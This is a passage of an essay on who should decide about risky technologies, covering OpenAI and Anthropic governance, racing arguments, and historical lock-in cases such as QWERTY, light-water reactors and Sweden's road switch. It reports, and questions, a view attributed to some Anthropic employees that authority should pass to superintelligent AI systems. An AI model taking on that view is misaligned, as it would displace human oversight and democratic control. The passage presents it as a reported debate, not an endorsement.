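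Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that the jurors heard three weeks of testimony but did not decide whether OpenAI had violated its original nonprofit structure. The verdict clears OpenAI of liability without settling whether it kept its promises. It also shows that a founding mission can be a weak legal check, since even a co-founder who had given tens of millions of dollars could not get that question decided.

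### Checks in place of a public decision

Companies that ask for trust usually offer some limits on their own power. OpenAI's limits were unusually strict at first. It created a for-profit arm in 2019 but left a nonprofit board in charge and capped investors' returns, at 100 times their money for the earliest investors. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, the company explained that without a cap it might have an incentive to "risk deploying something potentially catastrophically dangerous".

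In October 2025 OpenAI dropped the cap and turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must consider a stated public purpose as well as profit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, can still appoint and remove the company's directors. But it received only about 26 percent of the shares, and later share issues have reduced this to about 22.5 percent. At first nearly the same people sat on both boards, so the directors were mostly overseeing themselves. The attorneys general of California and Delaware imposed conditions before allowing the change, so public officials provided part of the check on the company.

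OpenAI's stated purpose has changed too. In its early filings, it wrote of helping the world "build safe AI technology". The governance scholar Alnoor Ebrahim objects that neither the foundation's mission nor the company's now mentions safety explicitly, which he argues will make it hard to hold their boards accountable for it (Fortune, 2026).

The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in the company and can elect a majority of its directors. The trust is meant to let some directors put the public interest ahead of profit without fear that shareholders will dismiss them. But when Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it said that a large enough majority of shareholders could change it without the trustees' consent. The trustees also choose their own successors, so the public has no more say in who they are than in who runs the company. Anthropic sold shares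 to the public in November 2026, and its new investors may be less patient than its early ones.

Developers also publish safety frameworks, which list the dangerous abilities they test for and the precautions they will take if a model has them. Outside evaluators, including government institutes, test some models before release. This helps the public, because outsiders can compare what a company does with what it promised. But the company writes the framework and often decides how much the evaluators see. In 2025 OpenAI added a provision that lets it relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The provision makes commercial sense, but it lets the least careful developer influence other developers' standards.

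Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reports that in November 2026 more than two dozen people familiar with discussions at Anthropic and OpenAI told Axios that employees were asking whether some internal models could safely be released at all. It is encouraging that employees ask this, but the public learned of it because people talked to reporters.

### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

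On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board used its strongest power and dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered jobs to him and any staff who wanted to follow. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Altman was back within five days. ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* reports that he returned after a change of board. Only one of the directors who had voted him out kept a seat.

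The board had the legal right to dismiss the chief executive, but it could not run OpenAI without its staff or Microsoft's computers. Many employees were also about to be able to sell their shares at a high price. In their 2017 email, Brockman and Sutskever had rejected Musk's view that their ability to leave was their greatest power, arguing that a company on track to AGI would matter more than any individual. But in 2023, threatening to leave together gave the staff more power than the board, and they used it to restore the chief executive. Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, signed their letter.

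The case is weaker evidence about safety than people often suppose. The directors explained the dismissal badly, and a law firm that later reviewed it for the new board attributed it to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety. So we can't tell whether staff would have resisted a board that clearly described a dangerous model and asked for a delay. But a check that works only when employees and investors agree with it gives the rest of the public little protection. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has not faced a comparable public test.

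### Are the careful developers a fair sample?

The argument from responsible leadership assumes that leading developers judge danger at least as well as anyone else. But they are leading partly because they thought the project worthwhile. Suppose 100 equally able people consider building a technology worth −1 to society, and their estimates have the same errors as in the earlier model of the unilateralist's curse. About 16 of them will judge it beneficial and go ahead. Those 16 will sincerely estimate its value at about +0.5 on average.

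The people who start AI companies may also be the ones who trust their rivals least. Someone who thought Google was careful enough would have had less reason to found OpenAI. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, partly because they disagreed with the company about safety, and Musk started xAI in 2023. At most one of these companies can be the most careful, so the others are wrong about the quality on which their claim to lead depends.

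Insiders know more than the public, and their past forecasts are a reasonable test of how much this helps. In July 2017 Sutskever expected convincing chatbots within three years, which was only a few years too early and much closer than most outsiders would have come. But he also wrongly expected robotics to be "completely solved" within three years, and OpenAI to fully solve the problem of adversarial examples, inputs designed to fool a model, by the end of the following month. In January 2018 Brockman believed that OpenAI was on course to solve safety "at least in broad strokes" in the next three years, which did not happen either.

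Musk erred in the other direction. In December 2018 he wrote that, without dramatic changes, OpenAI's chance of being relevant beside Google was zero, "Not 1%." OpenAI also worried too much about GPT-2, a language model whose full weights it withheld for nine months in 2019. Altman now calls that worry "misplaced". The mistake about GPT-2 caused a short delay, but misjudging a dangerous system as safe might be impossible to undo.

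These examples come from a few emails and can't show how well insiders judge danger in general. They suggest that people can be very good at building AI without reliably judging when it will be safe. Their knowledge may be most useful as evidence for someone who does not stand to gain from the answer.

### Would holding back only change who leads?

The other premise is that if careful developers stood back, careless ones or rival states would take their place. Suppose a careful developer would have a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster if it led, and its rival a 20 percent chance. If both compete and the careful developer has a 60 percent chance of leading, the overall risk is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 20, or 14 percent. If the careful developer stands back and the rival carries on, the risk is 20 percent. On these figures, the careful developer should compete.

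But competition may also make developers cut corners, so the last column of the table adds 5 percentage points to each developer's risk when both compete. The bottom row assumes that if both hold back, they can use the time to reduce the risk to 5 percent.

| What happens | Risk if competition changes nothing | Risk if both cut corners |
|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 14% | 19% |
| The careful developer holds back, its rival does not | 20% | 20% |
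| Both hold back | 5% | 5% |

If competition does not make developers less careful, holding back is better only when the rival has more than a 40 percent chance of following. If competition makes both cut corners, a chance of about 7 percent is enough. The argument for leading therefore depends less on whether the rival is careless than on how the race changes everyone's behaviour and whether others would follow a developer that held back.

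The history of OpenAI gives some reason to doubt that a careful developer can join the race without intensifying it. OpenAI's founders wanted to avoid a dangerous race but ended up in one. In an early message in *OpenAI email archives from Musk v Altman*, Brockman hoped to enter the field as a neutral group and turn the discussion towards "humanity winning". Instead, ChatGPT's success led Google to hurry its own products, and former insiders started two more competitors. Google might have released a chatbot soon anyway, so nobody can say how much time was lost.

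The founders once thought that standing back could be useful. In the Charter, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. The promise would typically apply once the project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI would judge whether a rival qualified, so the promise was easy to escape. Altman did not repeat it in the principles of 2026, though he expects periods when developers will have to work with governments and one another before they go further.

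Rivals may now be more willing to follow one another. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest laboratories all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours in September 2026. Endorsing this is easy, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that nobody else would ever consider holding back. China is the harder case. When Musk read in 2017 that China planned to lead the world in AI, he warned his colleagues that it would "do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop". If he was right, faster American progress would also give China more to steal, so his warning is a clearer argument for better security than for speed.

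### If knowledge gives a right to decide, why stop at people?

A dispute in November 2026 was about a further step, developers handing decisions to the AI systems they build. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) cited unnamed people familiar with internal discussions, reporting that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems once it was safe. She also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said in February that people would want to hand decisions to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". He had also said that people should stay in charge in many cases even if they decide less well.

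Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Altman said he wanted people "to have the agency over the future", and elsewhere called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Neither named Anthropic, though both run businesses that compete with it. Mills also reported that some AI leaders privately feared that talk of a handover would feed the public backlash against AI.

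Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will. According to Castro, he wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" and that society should never give up self-determination or legitimacy "at the altar of efficiency or security". He distinguished letting AI govern from letting it finish a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, quoted him as saying that his rivals repeated slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". Constantin (2026) reported in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* that Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with that criticism. Axios stood by its report, and The Straits Times pointed out in *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans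 to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) that Amodei had not addressed his earlier remarks.

The distinction between tasks and government is sensible, but some of Amodei's examples are hard to classify as one or the other. In a 2024 essay he imagined an economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to their judgment of what to reward in people, perhaps based on human values. That could be described as a task, but deciding who gets what is also a large part of governing.

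The dispute exposes a problem for anyone who thinks those who understand AI best should decide about it. If knowing more is enough to justify a company's authority, a system that knows more than the company has a better claim to it. Amodei avoids that conclusion by putting legitimacy above efficiency, but this principle applies to chief executives as well as machines. Altman seems to accept this, since he writes that key decisions should not be "just made by AI labs". The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* questions how this would work while the labs spend millions on lobbying, and notes that OpenAI could give everyone access to AI and still remain its central provider.

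## How often early choices have fixed an inferior technology

Economists have argued for forty years about how often real markets settle on the worse of two designs, as they can in Arthur's model. The debate has centered on a few cases, most famously the typewriter keyboard.

### The keyboard

In 1867 Christopher Latham Sholes, a printer in Milwaukee, applied for a patent on a writing machine. Its letters sat on metal bars that swung up and struck the paper from below, where the typist could not see the print. If a bar stuck, the machine kept printing the same letter until somebody lifted the carriage to look. Sholes spent six years rearranging the letters to reduce the jams. In 1873 mechanics at Remington, the arms maker, finished the QWERTY arrangement. Its top row contained every letter of TYPE WRITER, so a salesman could type the name quickly.

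*Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) used the history of the QWERTY keyboard as an example of lock-in. QWERTY's early lead was small, with little more than 5,000 machines using the layout in the United States at the start of the 1880s. Rival makers were soon selling typewriters without the bars that jammed. Some of these had the "Ideal" keyboard, which put the letters DHIATENSOR in the home row, where the typist's fingers rest, because those ten letters can spell more than 70 percent of English words. But by the mid-1890s the industry was moving to QWERTY, even though the mechanical reason for the layout was disappearing.

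David attributes QWERTY's dominance to touch typing, which appeared in the late 1880s and used Remington's QWERTY keyboard from the start. Typists' skills were worth most on the machines employers owned, and employers wanted machines that the available typists could use. As more people learned QWERTY, everyone else had more reason to choose it. Manufacturers could also rearrange keys more easily than trained typists could relearn them, so the manufacturers adapted to the typists.

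David compares the process to drawing balls from an urn that starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Whoever draws a ball puts it back with another of the same colour. If the first ball is red, the chance of drawing red next rises to 2/3. In this simple version, both colours normally keep a share, and every final split is equally likely. But if each colour's chance is proportional to the square of its number of balls, the chance of red is 4/5 after one red draw and 9/10 after two, and eventually every draw is the same colour. Lock-in therefore requires a technology's attraction to new users to grow faster than its share of the market.

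None of this shows that QWERTY was a bad layout. To argue that it was, David compared it with the keyboard that August Dvorak and W. L. Dealey patented in 1932. He wrote that US Navy experiments in the 1940s had found typists so much faster on the Dvorak keyboard that retraining them paid for itself within ten days of full-time work.

Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, reexamined the records of typing experiments and found "virtually no evidence" that QWERTY was inferior. A post on Yarchive, an archive of online discussions, describes some of the problems with the Navy study. The two groups of typists were not comparable, and the Navy measured their progress differently. It compared the Dvorak group's first day with its last, but the QWERTY group's average over the first four days with its average over the last four. If every typist had gained one word a minute each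 day for 20 days, the first method would have shown a gain of 19 words a minute and the second only 16.

Earle Strong ran a more careful test in 1956 for the General Services Administration, which buys equipment for the American government. He retrained a group of QWERTY typists on Dvorak, and they needed 100 hours to regain their old speed, according to the online article *Dvorak keyboard layout*. He then gave them more practice while an equally able group practised on QWERTY, and found no advantage for Dvorak.

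If Dvorak made someone who types all day just 5 percent faster, that person would recover a hundred hours of training after 2,000 hours of typing, or about a year. The economic historian Deirdre McCloskey therefore asked David why an insurance company with 3,000 typists had not found it profitable to switch. David (1999), in *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!*, calls this reasoning circular because it assumes that markets correct their own failures. He had also pointed out in 1985 that a firm has little reason to pay for a skill that its employees can take to another job.

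That is a fair explanation of why employers did not act, but typists could have retrained themselves. By the 1980s the Apple IIc computer had a switch that changed its keyboard to Dvorak, so hardware was no longer an obstacle. The most likely explanation is that Dvorak gives a trained typist little or no advantage.

Beginners have no old typing habits to unlearn. In *Dvorak and QWERTY Keyboards*, Joyce and Moxley found that young children new to typing produced accurate responses faster on Dvorak, but they tested only four children, none of whom became a proficient touch typist.

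Dvorak did not exist in the 1890s, so to test whether the industry chose badly, we would have to compare QWERTY with the Ideal keyboard on the machines of the time. Kay (2013), in *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, examines those early conditions and concludes that QWERTY and its foreign relatives, such as the French AZERTY, were highly efficient adaptations to their users' needs and technical problems. If Kay is right, the choice of QWERTY lasted, but it was not a bad choice when it was made.

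### Three degrees of path dependence

Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, argue that people who talk about path dependence tend to mix up three claims. In what they call the first degree, an early choice has lasting effects but does no harm. A child who parts his hair on the left may do so for life and lose nothing by it. In the second degree, people later regret the choice but could not have known better when they made it. In the third degree, people knew of a better choice and could have made it, but did not.

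Liebowitz and Margolis call only third-degree path dependence a remediable error, because they think an economy should be judged against what somebody could actually have done. If choosing better would have required knowing the future, then neither a market nor a government made an avoidable mistake.

They think third-degree cases are rare because someone who knows of a better option can usually profit from it. In the figures from Arthur that they examine, technology A returns 10 + 0.1n, as in the earlier example, but technology B returns 4 + 0.3n, where n is the number of previous adopters. If nobody knows that B will improve faster, choosing A is bad luck. If the owner of B knows, the owner can subsidise the first users and recover the money later. A hundred adopters would get a total of 1,885 from B but only 1,495 from A, so the owner of B can afford to outbid the owner of A. A third-degree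 error can happen only if somebody knows that B is better but fails to profit from it, and adopters consider only their own immediate payoff.

Sony's early lead in video recorders did not make Betamax the lasting standard. Sony began selling its Betamax machine in April 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for about two years. The rival VHS format used a larger cassette, which held more tape and so could record for longer. When the American company RCA started selling VHS machines in the summer of 1977, the machines could record for four hours, enough for a football game. VHS was outselling Betamax in the United States within months, and by 1984 every manufacturer except Sony had adopted it.

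Beta had the early lead but lost to VHS, which buyers liked better. *Consumer Reports* preferred the VHS picture in two reviews and the Beta picture in one, and found no difference in a fourth, although many people remember Beta as the better format.

This is good evidence that a market can leave its first path, though the conditions were favourable. Most future buyers did not yet own a recorder, and people who mainly wanted to tape television at home had little reason to care which format their neighbours used. David notes that neither camp had foreseen the importance of prerecorded films and rental shops, which later made a shared format much more valuable. A better format that arrived after rental shops had stocked up on VHS tapes would have found it harder to win buyers.

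### David's reply

David's complaint that his critics consider the costs too late also applies to the three degrees of path dependence. People usually patch a poor technology before it ruins them, and each patch may be a sensible investment even if the total cost is enormous.

Suppose a design will last 30 years and needs repairs costing 2 a year, while replacing it would cost 40 at any time. After 15 years the remaining repairs will cost 30, so keeping the design is right. But over its whole life the repairs cost 60. If a design that needed no repairs would have cost only 5 more at the outset, the early choice wasted 55, and someone who examined only the decision in year 15 would miss that loss.

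David's own example is the millennium bug. Programmers had saved memory by storing years as two digits, and by the late 1990s companies and governments were paying to find and correct the dates before 2000 arrived. David estimated the cost at $300 billion. McCloskey thought this small compared with the world economy. David replied that it was about as much as foreign direct investment in emerging markets over the previous decade, and that few economists would call that too small to study.

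Liebowitz and Margolis's definition covers some of this, because it includes an error that people could once have avoided, even if it is now too expensive to correct. But they would still ask whether anyone knew about the better choice when it was cheap. For the millennium bug, the answer is probably yes for programs written in the 1980s and 1990s, when programmers knew 2000 was approaching. It is less clear for programs from the 1960s, when memory was expensive and few people expected the code to last so long.

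The two sides also disagree about who bears the burden of proof. Liebowitz and Margolis want a documented case of a remediable error before they accept that markets make such errors. David answers that under increasing returns, economic theory gives no reason to expect the best technology to win, so anyone who says the loss is small should have to show it. He is right about the theory, but that isn't evidence that markets have chosen badly, and a government that wants to intervene needs to know roughly how large the loss is.

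David also objected on the question of who might supply the remedy. Liebowitz and Margolis took the test of remediability from the economist Oliver Williamson, who distinguished remedies that private parties can arrange from those that need public action. A law may make a better path attainable even when no entrepreneur can make money by organising the move.

Both sides concede more than their tone suggests. David wrote in 1985 that his story did not show how much of the world works this way, and in 1999 that keyboards and railway gauges are unusual in having stayed the same for so long. Liebowitz and Margolis accept that first- and second-degree path dependence is common. Many second-degree cases should worry anyone who fears premature commitment, because the people choosing might have known better if they had waited.

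### Light-water reactors

In his 1999 reply, David complained that his critics were obsessed with keyboards and ignored more important cases. He cited the light-water nuclear reactor as a plainly inferior technology. Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, tells the reactor's history and is more cautious about calling it inferior.

A reactor splits uranium atoms, which release neutrons that split more atoms. Most designs need a moderator, which slows the neutrons so they split atoms more readily, and a coolant to carry away the heat. A light-water reactor uses ordinary water for both, but it needs enriched uranium. Heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, absorbs fewer neutrons and lets a reactor run on natural uranium, but it is expensive to produce. Other designs used a graphite moderator with a gas coolant, or a liquid metal coolant.

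In 1955 engineers knew of about 100 types of reactor that were not obviously impractical. By 1958 they were seriously considering about 12. The early cost estimates gave little reason to prefer any one type. In a 1954 summary, the estimated cost of electricity was 6.4 mills (thousandths of a dollar) per kilowatt-hour from one kind of light-water reactor, 6.5 from a fast breeder and 6.8 from another kind of light-water reactor. A sodium-graphite design had the highest estimate, 10.3 mills, but according to the summary even this gap might be within the margin of error.

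The US Navy had already chosen a reactor design for its submarines. Captain Hyman Rickover, who ran its reactor programme, wanted a submarine that could stay under water for long periods, so the reactor had to be compact and reliable, and the price of its electricity hardly mattered. He settled on light water before all the comparative studies were finished. The Navy's contractors, chiefly Westinghouse, then spent years and a great deal of public money making it work.

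After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, the American government became anxious to show that it also led in peaceful uses of the atom. A light-water reactor was the quickest way to do so, because the Navy had already developed the technology. The Atomic Energy Commission, the agency in charge of civilian reactors, wanted more research before anyone built a full-scale plant, but was overruled. Rickover's team adapted work on a reactor for an aircraft carrier, and the plant at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, began producing electricity in 1957. By the end of 1960 the Navy had launched 13 nuclear ships and had another 33 under construction.

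American subsidies then helped spread the light water reactor abroad. Six European countries had founded Euratom, a common nuclear energy organisation, and France hoped it would spread the French gas-graphite reactor. But Euratom's agreement with the United States limited American support to reactor types tested in America, which favoured Westinghouse, General Electric and their European subsidiaries. Europe's willingness to buy light water reactors reassured American utilities, whose own orders then reassured the Europeans. France gave up gas-graphite reactors in 1969.

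The manufacturers also subsidized early sales to build a market. In 1963 General Electric offered to build the Oyster Creek nuclear plant in New Jersey at a fixed price and to bear any unforeseen costs. It promised electricity at 4 mills per kilowatt-hour, 60 percent below the figure the Atomic Energy Commission had quoted a year earlier. American utilities ordered 13 nuclear stations between 1962 and 1965. Liebowitz and Margolis expect the owner of a good technology to offer this kind of early subsidy, but an owner who is merely optimistic, or already has a head start, can offer one too.

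Buyers committed to large light-water reactors well before there was evidence of how they would perform. In 1968 the largest one that had operated for at least a year produced 200 megawatts, while the average one ordered that year was to produce 926. Many of the cost savings that manufacturers promised for the larger plants never appeared.

Experience did bring some savings. Cowan cites an estimate that completing a first plant cut the cost of later ones by 12 percent, and completing a second cut it by another 4 percent. After those two plants, a rival that had started at the same cost would have cost nearly a fifth more than light water. When Cowan counted the reactors under construction outside the Soviet Union, about four fifths were light water.

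### Was light water worse?

Cowan's main evidence is the load factor, which is the electricity a reactor produces as a share of what it would produce at full power all year. Light-water reactors averaged 63 percent and heavy-water reactors 73 percent. A heavy-water plant would therefore produce about 16 percent more electricity than a light-water plant of the same size, so it could cost somewhat more to build and still produce cheaper electricity. Part of the gap comes from the design, since Canada's heavy-water Candu reactors can refuel without shutting down, as light-water reactors must.

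But the averages do not adjust for differences in regulation, as Cowan says in a note. If each country is given equal weight, light water looks much better because it did extremely well in Belgium and Sweden, but it still trails heavy water. The heavy-water figure also depends largely on Canada, so it partly measures how well one country ran its plants.

Cowan's cost comparison with Canada also favours heavy water, but the size of the advantage depends on an assumption about management. The higher estimate uses the world average load factor, while the lower one assumes that Ontario Hydro, the utility that ran most of the Candu reactors, would have done better than average. Much of the data came from Ontario Hydro itself.

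Cowan admits that he cannot prove light water reactors inferior. He defines the superior technology as the one that would have brought the largest net benefit had it been the one to survive. To identify it, we would have to know how good heavy water or gas-graphite reactors would be with the money and experience that went to light water. Liebowitz and Margolis make the same point about the claim that electric cars might have beaten petrol ones with a century of development. They say such claims can't be refuted or supported with real examples.

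Later performance has weakened the argument based on load factors. American light-water reactors have had average load factors of around 90 percent since the early 2000s, mostly because their operators learned to run them better. In 1997 Ontario Hydro announced it would take seven of its older reactors out of service after years of poor maintenance. Anyone comparing the two designs in 2000 would have reached a different conclusion from Cowan's. That does not prove light water was the right choice either, because a technology that most of the world uses has far more chances to improve.

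The safety record is just as hard to interpret. Three light-water reactors melted down at Fukushima in 2011 after the plant lost power to its cooling systems, and supporters of some gas-cooled designs say the fuel in those designs would survive such a failure. But the worst accident, at Chernobyl in 1986, happened in a graphite-moderated reactor.

The market has not closed completely to other reactor designs. A high-temperature gas-cooled reactor at Shidao Bay in China appears on the cover of *Nuclear Power Reactors in the World* (2022), the International Atomic Energy Agency's yearly survey. In 2024 the American company TerraPower broke ground on a sodium-cooled plant in Wyoming. Both projects have had heavy government support, as light-water reactors did, and they come more than half a century after buyers settled on light water.

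Choosing light water in the 1950s was not a clear third-degree error, because nobody knew then that another design was better. But people knew they had not finished comparing the designs, and the Atomic Energy Commission asked for time to do more research. The choice is therefore a strong case of premature commitment, whether or not light water was the best reactor. The sceptics' categories do not account well for cases in which better information was attainable but a better choice was not yet known.

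This case is weaker evidence against markets, because a naval officer made the first choice, and governments hurried the technology into civilian use and paid to export it. It also offers no encouragement on Klein's question of whether governments get stuck on bad standards less often than markets do.

### Sweden changes sides

Swedes drove on the left until 1967, while their neighbours in Norway and Finland drove on the right. Most Swedish cars had the steering wheel on the left, which suits driving on the right, so overtaking was dangerous. Driving on the left had become the worse choice for Sweden, although neither side of the road is better in itself.

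No Swedish driver could switch to the right side of the road alone, and no company could make money by switching everyone. In a 1955 referendum, about 83 percent voted to keep driving on the left. The referendum was only advisory, and in 1963 parliament decided to switch anyway.

The Swedish government stopped most traffic early on Sunday 3 September 1967. At 4:50 the remaining vehicles halted and crossed to the right side of the road, and at 5:00 they drove on. Road crews had already moved signs and rebuilt junctions, bus companies had bought buses with doors on the right or converted old ones, and Stockholm had given up most of its trams. The switch cost about 600 million kronor, or roughly 80 per person. Accidents fell at first, presumably because drivers were nervous, but had returned to their usual level by 1969.

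Sweden had about three times as many cars in 1967 as in 1955, so the delay probably made switching to the right more expensive, but the country could still afford it after decades of driving on the left. By Liebowitz and Margolis's test, driving on the left was a remediable error once the benefits of switching exceeded the cost. Correcting it took public action, the kind of remedy David accused them of overlooking.

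Sweden was able to switch to driving on the right in one night in 1967 partly because most of Europe already did so. Everyone knew that the alternative worked, and nobody had to invent anything. A law passed that year ordering utilities to abandon light-water reactors could not have given them an equally large and experienced heavy-water industry overnight.

### When lock-in is likely, and how to tell whether it did harm

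These cases suggest that lock-in can have two causes. The first is that people stick with a choice because everyone else does, as Swedish drivers did. An authority that can move everyone at once can end this kind of lock-in, and the cost of switching depends mainly on how much equipment needs changing. The second is that the alternative never received the practice and investment that would have made it good. Ending this kind takes years of spending on a technology that looks worse and may never look better.

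The first problem is most serious when the parts of a system belong to different owners and wear out at different times. The online encyclopedia entry *Path dependence* explains, for example, that a railway line seldom changes its gauge unless its neighbours do too, so the owners have to pay for coordination as well as the physical work. Owning a better design doesn't always help. Dvorak held a patent on his keyboard, but the costly part of the system was the typists' training, which he did not own. Sony's lead was easier to overturn because a VHS machine was useful to its buyer immediately, even if nobody nearby had one.

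The second problem is most serious when each trial is expensive and takes years, and when one early customer, such as Rickover's Navy, pays for development without caring about the price. Buyers make it worse if they order the next generation of the leading design before seeing how the current one performs, because any poor results then come too late to affect the order.

Showing that lock-in did harm takes more evidence than showing that it happened. The best evidence would be records from the time showing that informed people judged a rival technology better and could have had it for a reasonable price. A fair trial between the designs is also useful if it tests the right thing. An employer can use Strong's experiment, for example, to decide whether to retrain its typists, but not to decide which keyboard beginners should learn.

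It is also easier to judge whether a technology was inferior if someone took the other path on a large scale, as Canada did with heavy-water reactors. Even then, the comparison needs to cover many years and more than one operator. A costly switch that people are glad of afterwards is good evidence that the old arrangement had become harmful, although it may have been a sensible choice at first. A technology's survival is poor evidence either way, because it may survive by being good or by being hard to replace.

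Nobody has produced a reliable figure for how often early choices fix an inferior technology. Economists picked the famous cases because something about them looked wrong, so counting the errors among them would exaggerate the rate. The count could also miss errors, because a rival that disappeared early leaves little evidence of how good it might have become. To make a fair estimate, researchers would list contests between technologies without regard to how they ended, then examine what the participants in each knew and could have found out before they chose.

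## How far single people have shaped major technologies

Hyman Rickover seems to have changed the course of nuclear power by choosing light-water reactors for the Navy's submarines. But any officer in his job would have had the same needs, and might well have picked the same reactor. To judge how much one person mattered, we have to guess what would have happened without them. It also helps to ask what the person decided, who could have stopped the decision, and how long it took to reverse.

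### Inventions that several people made at once

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 discoveries and inventions that more than one person had made independently at about the same time. According to AcaWiki's *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, they concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions exist and does not depend on any one inventor. At least six men, for example, claimed to be the first to run a railway on electricity. Kelly (2010) quotes Ogburn and Thomas asking whether the electric railway was not "inevitable" once people had railways and electric motors.

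Arthur (2007), in *The structure of invention*, describes invention as linking a need to an effect that can satisfy it, then finding or making the parts the idea requires. He suggests that because most of the parts already exist, people who face the same problem at the same time will often put together the same solution.

The sociologist Robert Merton went further than Ogburn and Thomas. *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes his view that all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples, so a discovery made only once is what needs explaining. But in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, Merton (1963) also warned that discoveries are inevitable only under conditions that nobody had properly identified. Historians who know who solved a problem seldom know how many others tried and failed. If funders supported only one team per problem to avoid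 duplication, he argued, the discovery might become "anything but inevitable", at least for a time. He thought a genius did the work of many lesser scientists, who would eventually have made the same discoveries between them.

Because a list of examples can't show how common simultaneous discovery is, Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* uses surveys and records, and finds low rates. A 1966 survey of 1,947 scientists implied that someone else would make the same discovery first in about 2.5 percent of projects. In structural biology, where researchers deposit their results in a shared database before publication, two or more teams had worked out the structures of closely related proteins in 2.9 percent of cases. Disputes at the American patent office suggest a far lower rate for patents, about 0.02 percent.

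Brian Potter found a much higher rate of multiple invention in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*. For 105 of about 190 major inventions from 1800 to 1970, more than one person had made a plausible attempt. Those attempts include workable descriptions and serious failures, so a stricter count is more useful here. In 72 cases, or 38 percent, more than one person succeeded or came close. Potter also tried to leave out imitators. Thomas Hancock, for instance, apparently began working on his process for hardening rubber only after studying a sample of Charles Goodyear's.

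The two results are compatible, because important problems attract more people. If there is a 2.5 percent chance each year that somebody else will make a discovery, the chance that nobody else makes it within 20 years is 0.975²⁰, or about 60 percent. If the yearly chance is 10 percent, which Clancy thinks possible for important ideas, the chance that nobody else makes it falls to about 12 percent. These calculations assume a constant yearly chance, but it may rise as related knowledge accumulates.

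The same arithmetic shows how little one person's withdrawal may achieve in a crowded field. Suppose five laboratories each have an independent 30 percent chance of building something this year. The chance that at least one succeeds is 83 percent, and it falls only to 76 percent if the most scrupulous laboratory withdraws. If there were only one laboratory, its withdrawal would reduce the chance from 30 percent to zero.

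### The trunk and the branches

People who call a technology inevitable usually mean that some version of it would have arrived. Even if they are right, its form and timing may not have been inevitable. Clancy compares knowledge to a tree whose main trunk is robust, while the positions of its branches and twigs are not.

Wars have provided some evidence for this. After 1914, scientists on each side had little access to the other side's journals, and the share of their citations going to enemy papers fell by 85 percent. Judging by their papers' titles, the two groups worked on increasingly different subjects until the war ended. During the Cold War, Soviet mathematicians developed whole fields that Americans had barely touched. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on a problem for 20 years before he asked a Soviet colleague, who could draw on a large body of work on such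 questions.

Much of a technology's harm can depend on which version is adopted, as with the choice between fuels or reactors. Someone who places the first few orders, before the market locks in to one version, can influence that choice more than a far richer person could ten years later.

### Edison's current

Thomas Edison opened his Pearl Street power station in New York in 1882. It supplied direct current (DC), which flows one way, at 110 volts. According to Millard's *Thomas Edison, The Battle of the Systems*, he chose that voltage because higher ones made his lamps unsteady and shocks more dangerous. But at 110 volts, the copper needed to carry current further than about a mile cost too much. Alternating current (AC), which reverses direction many times a second, can easily be raised to a high voltage to travel long distances and lowered again for the customer. George Westinghouse began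 selling it in 1886.

Edison responded with a campaign to show that AC was deadly, and his engineers killed dogs, calves and horses with it. David (1992), in *Heroes, herds and hysteresis in technological history*, argues that Edison was acting rationally, although the story is usually told as one of a stubborn old inventor. On this account, Edison could no longer hope to control the whole industry and wanted to leave it, so he gained from slowing the rush to his rival while he and his partners arranged their exit.

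Edison couldn't hold the industry to DC for long. In 1892 financiers merged his company with a competitor to form General Electric, where he got only a nominal place on the board, as Millard notes in *Thomas Edison and the Theory and Practice of Innovation*. The new company promptly started making AC equipment. In 1895 the builders of the large power plant at Niagara Falls chose AC too.

Yet New York's last DC customer lost the service only in 2007, 125 years after Pearl Street opened, according to *AC vs. DC*, an article on the engineering history site ETHW. Edison's obstinacy explains little of DC's long survival. Charles Steinmetz, a leading AC engineer, recommended in 1896 that cities with enough customers keep distributing DC, which ran better motors and let batteries take over during a failure. The rotary converter, which turned one current into the other, let a distant AC station feed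 an old DC network. In *Paul A. David*, a memoir of the economist, Guinnane and Wright (2023) report his finding with Julie Ann Bunn that the timing of this device was critical to how the American system developed.

Without Edison, people would still have had electric light, since Joseph Swan and others were already making lamps. Long-distance lines would still have come to use AC. His influence is clearest in details that later builders had to match. American homes, for example, still run on about 120 volts, close to the voltage he chose for his lamps.

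### De Lesseps's two canals

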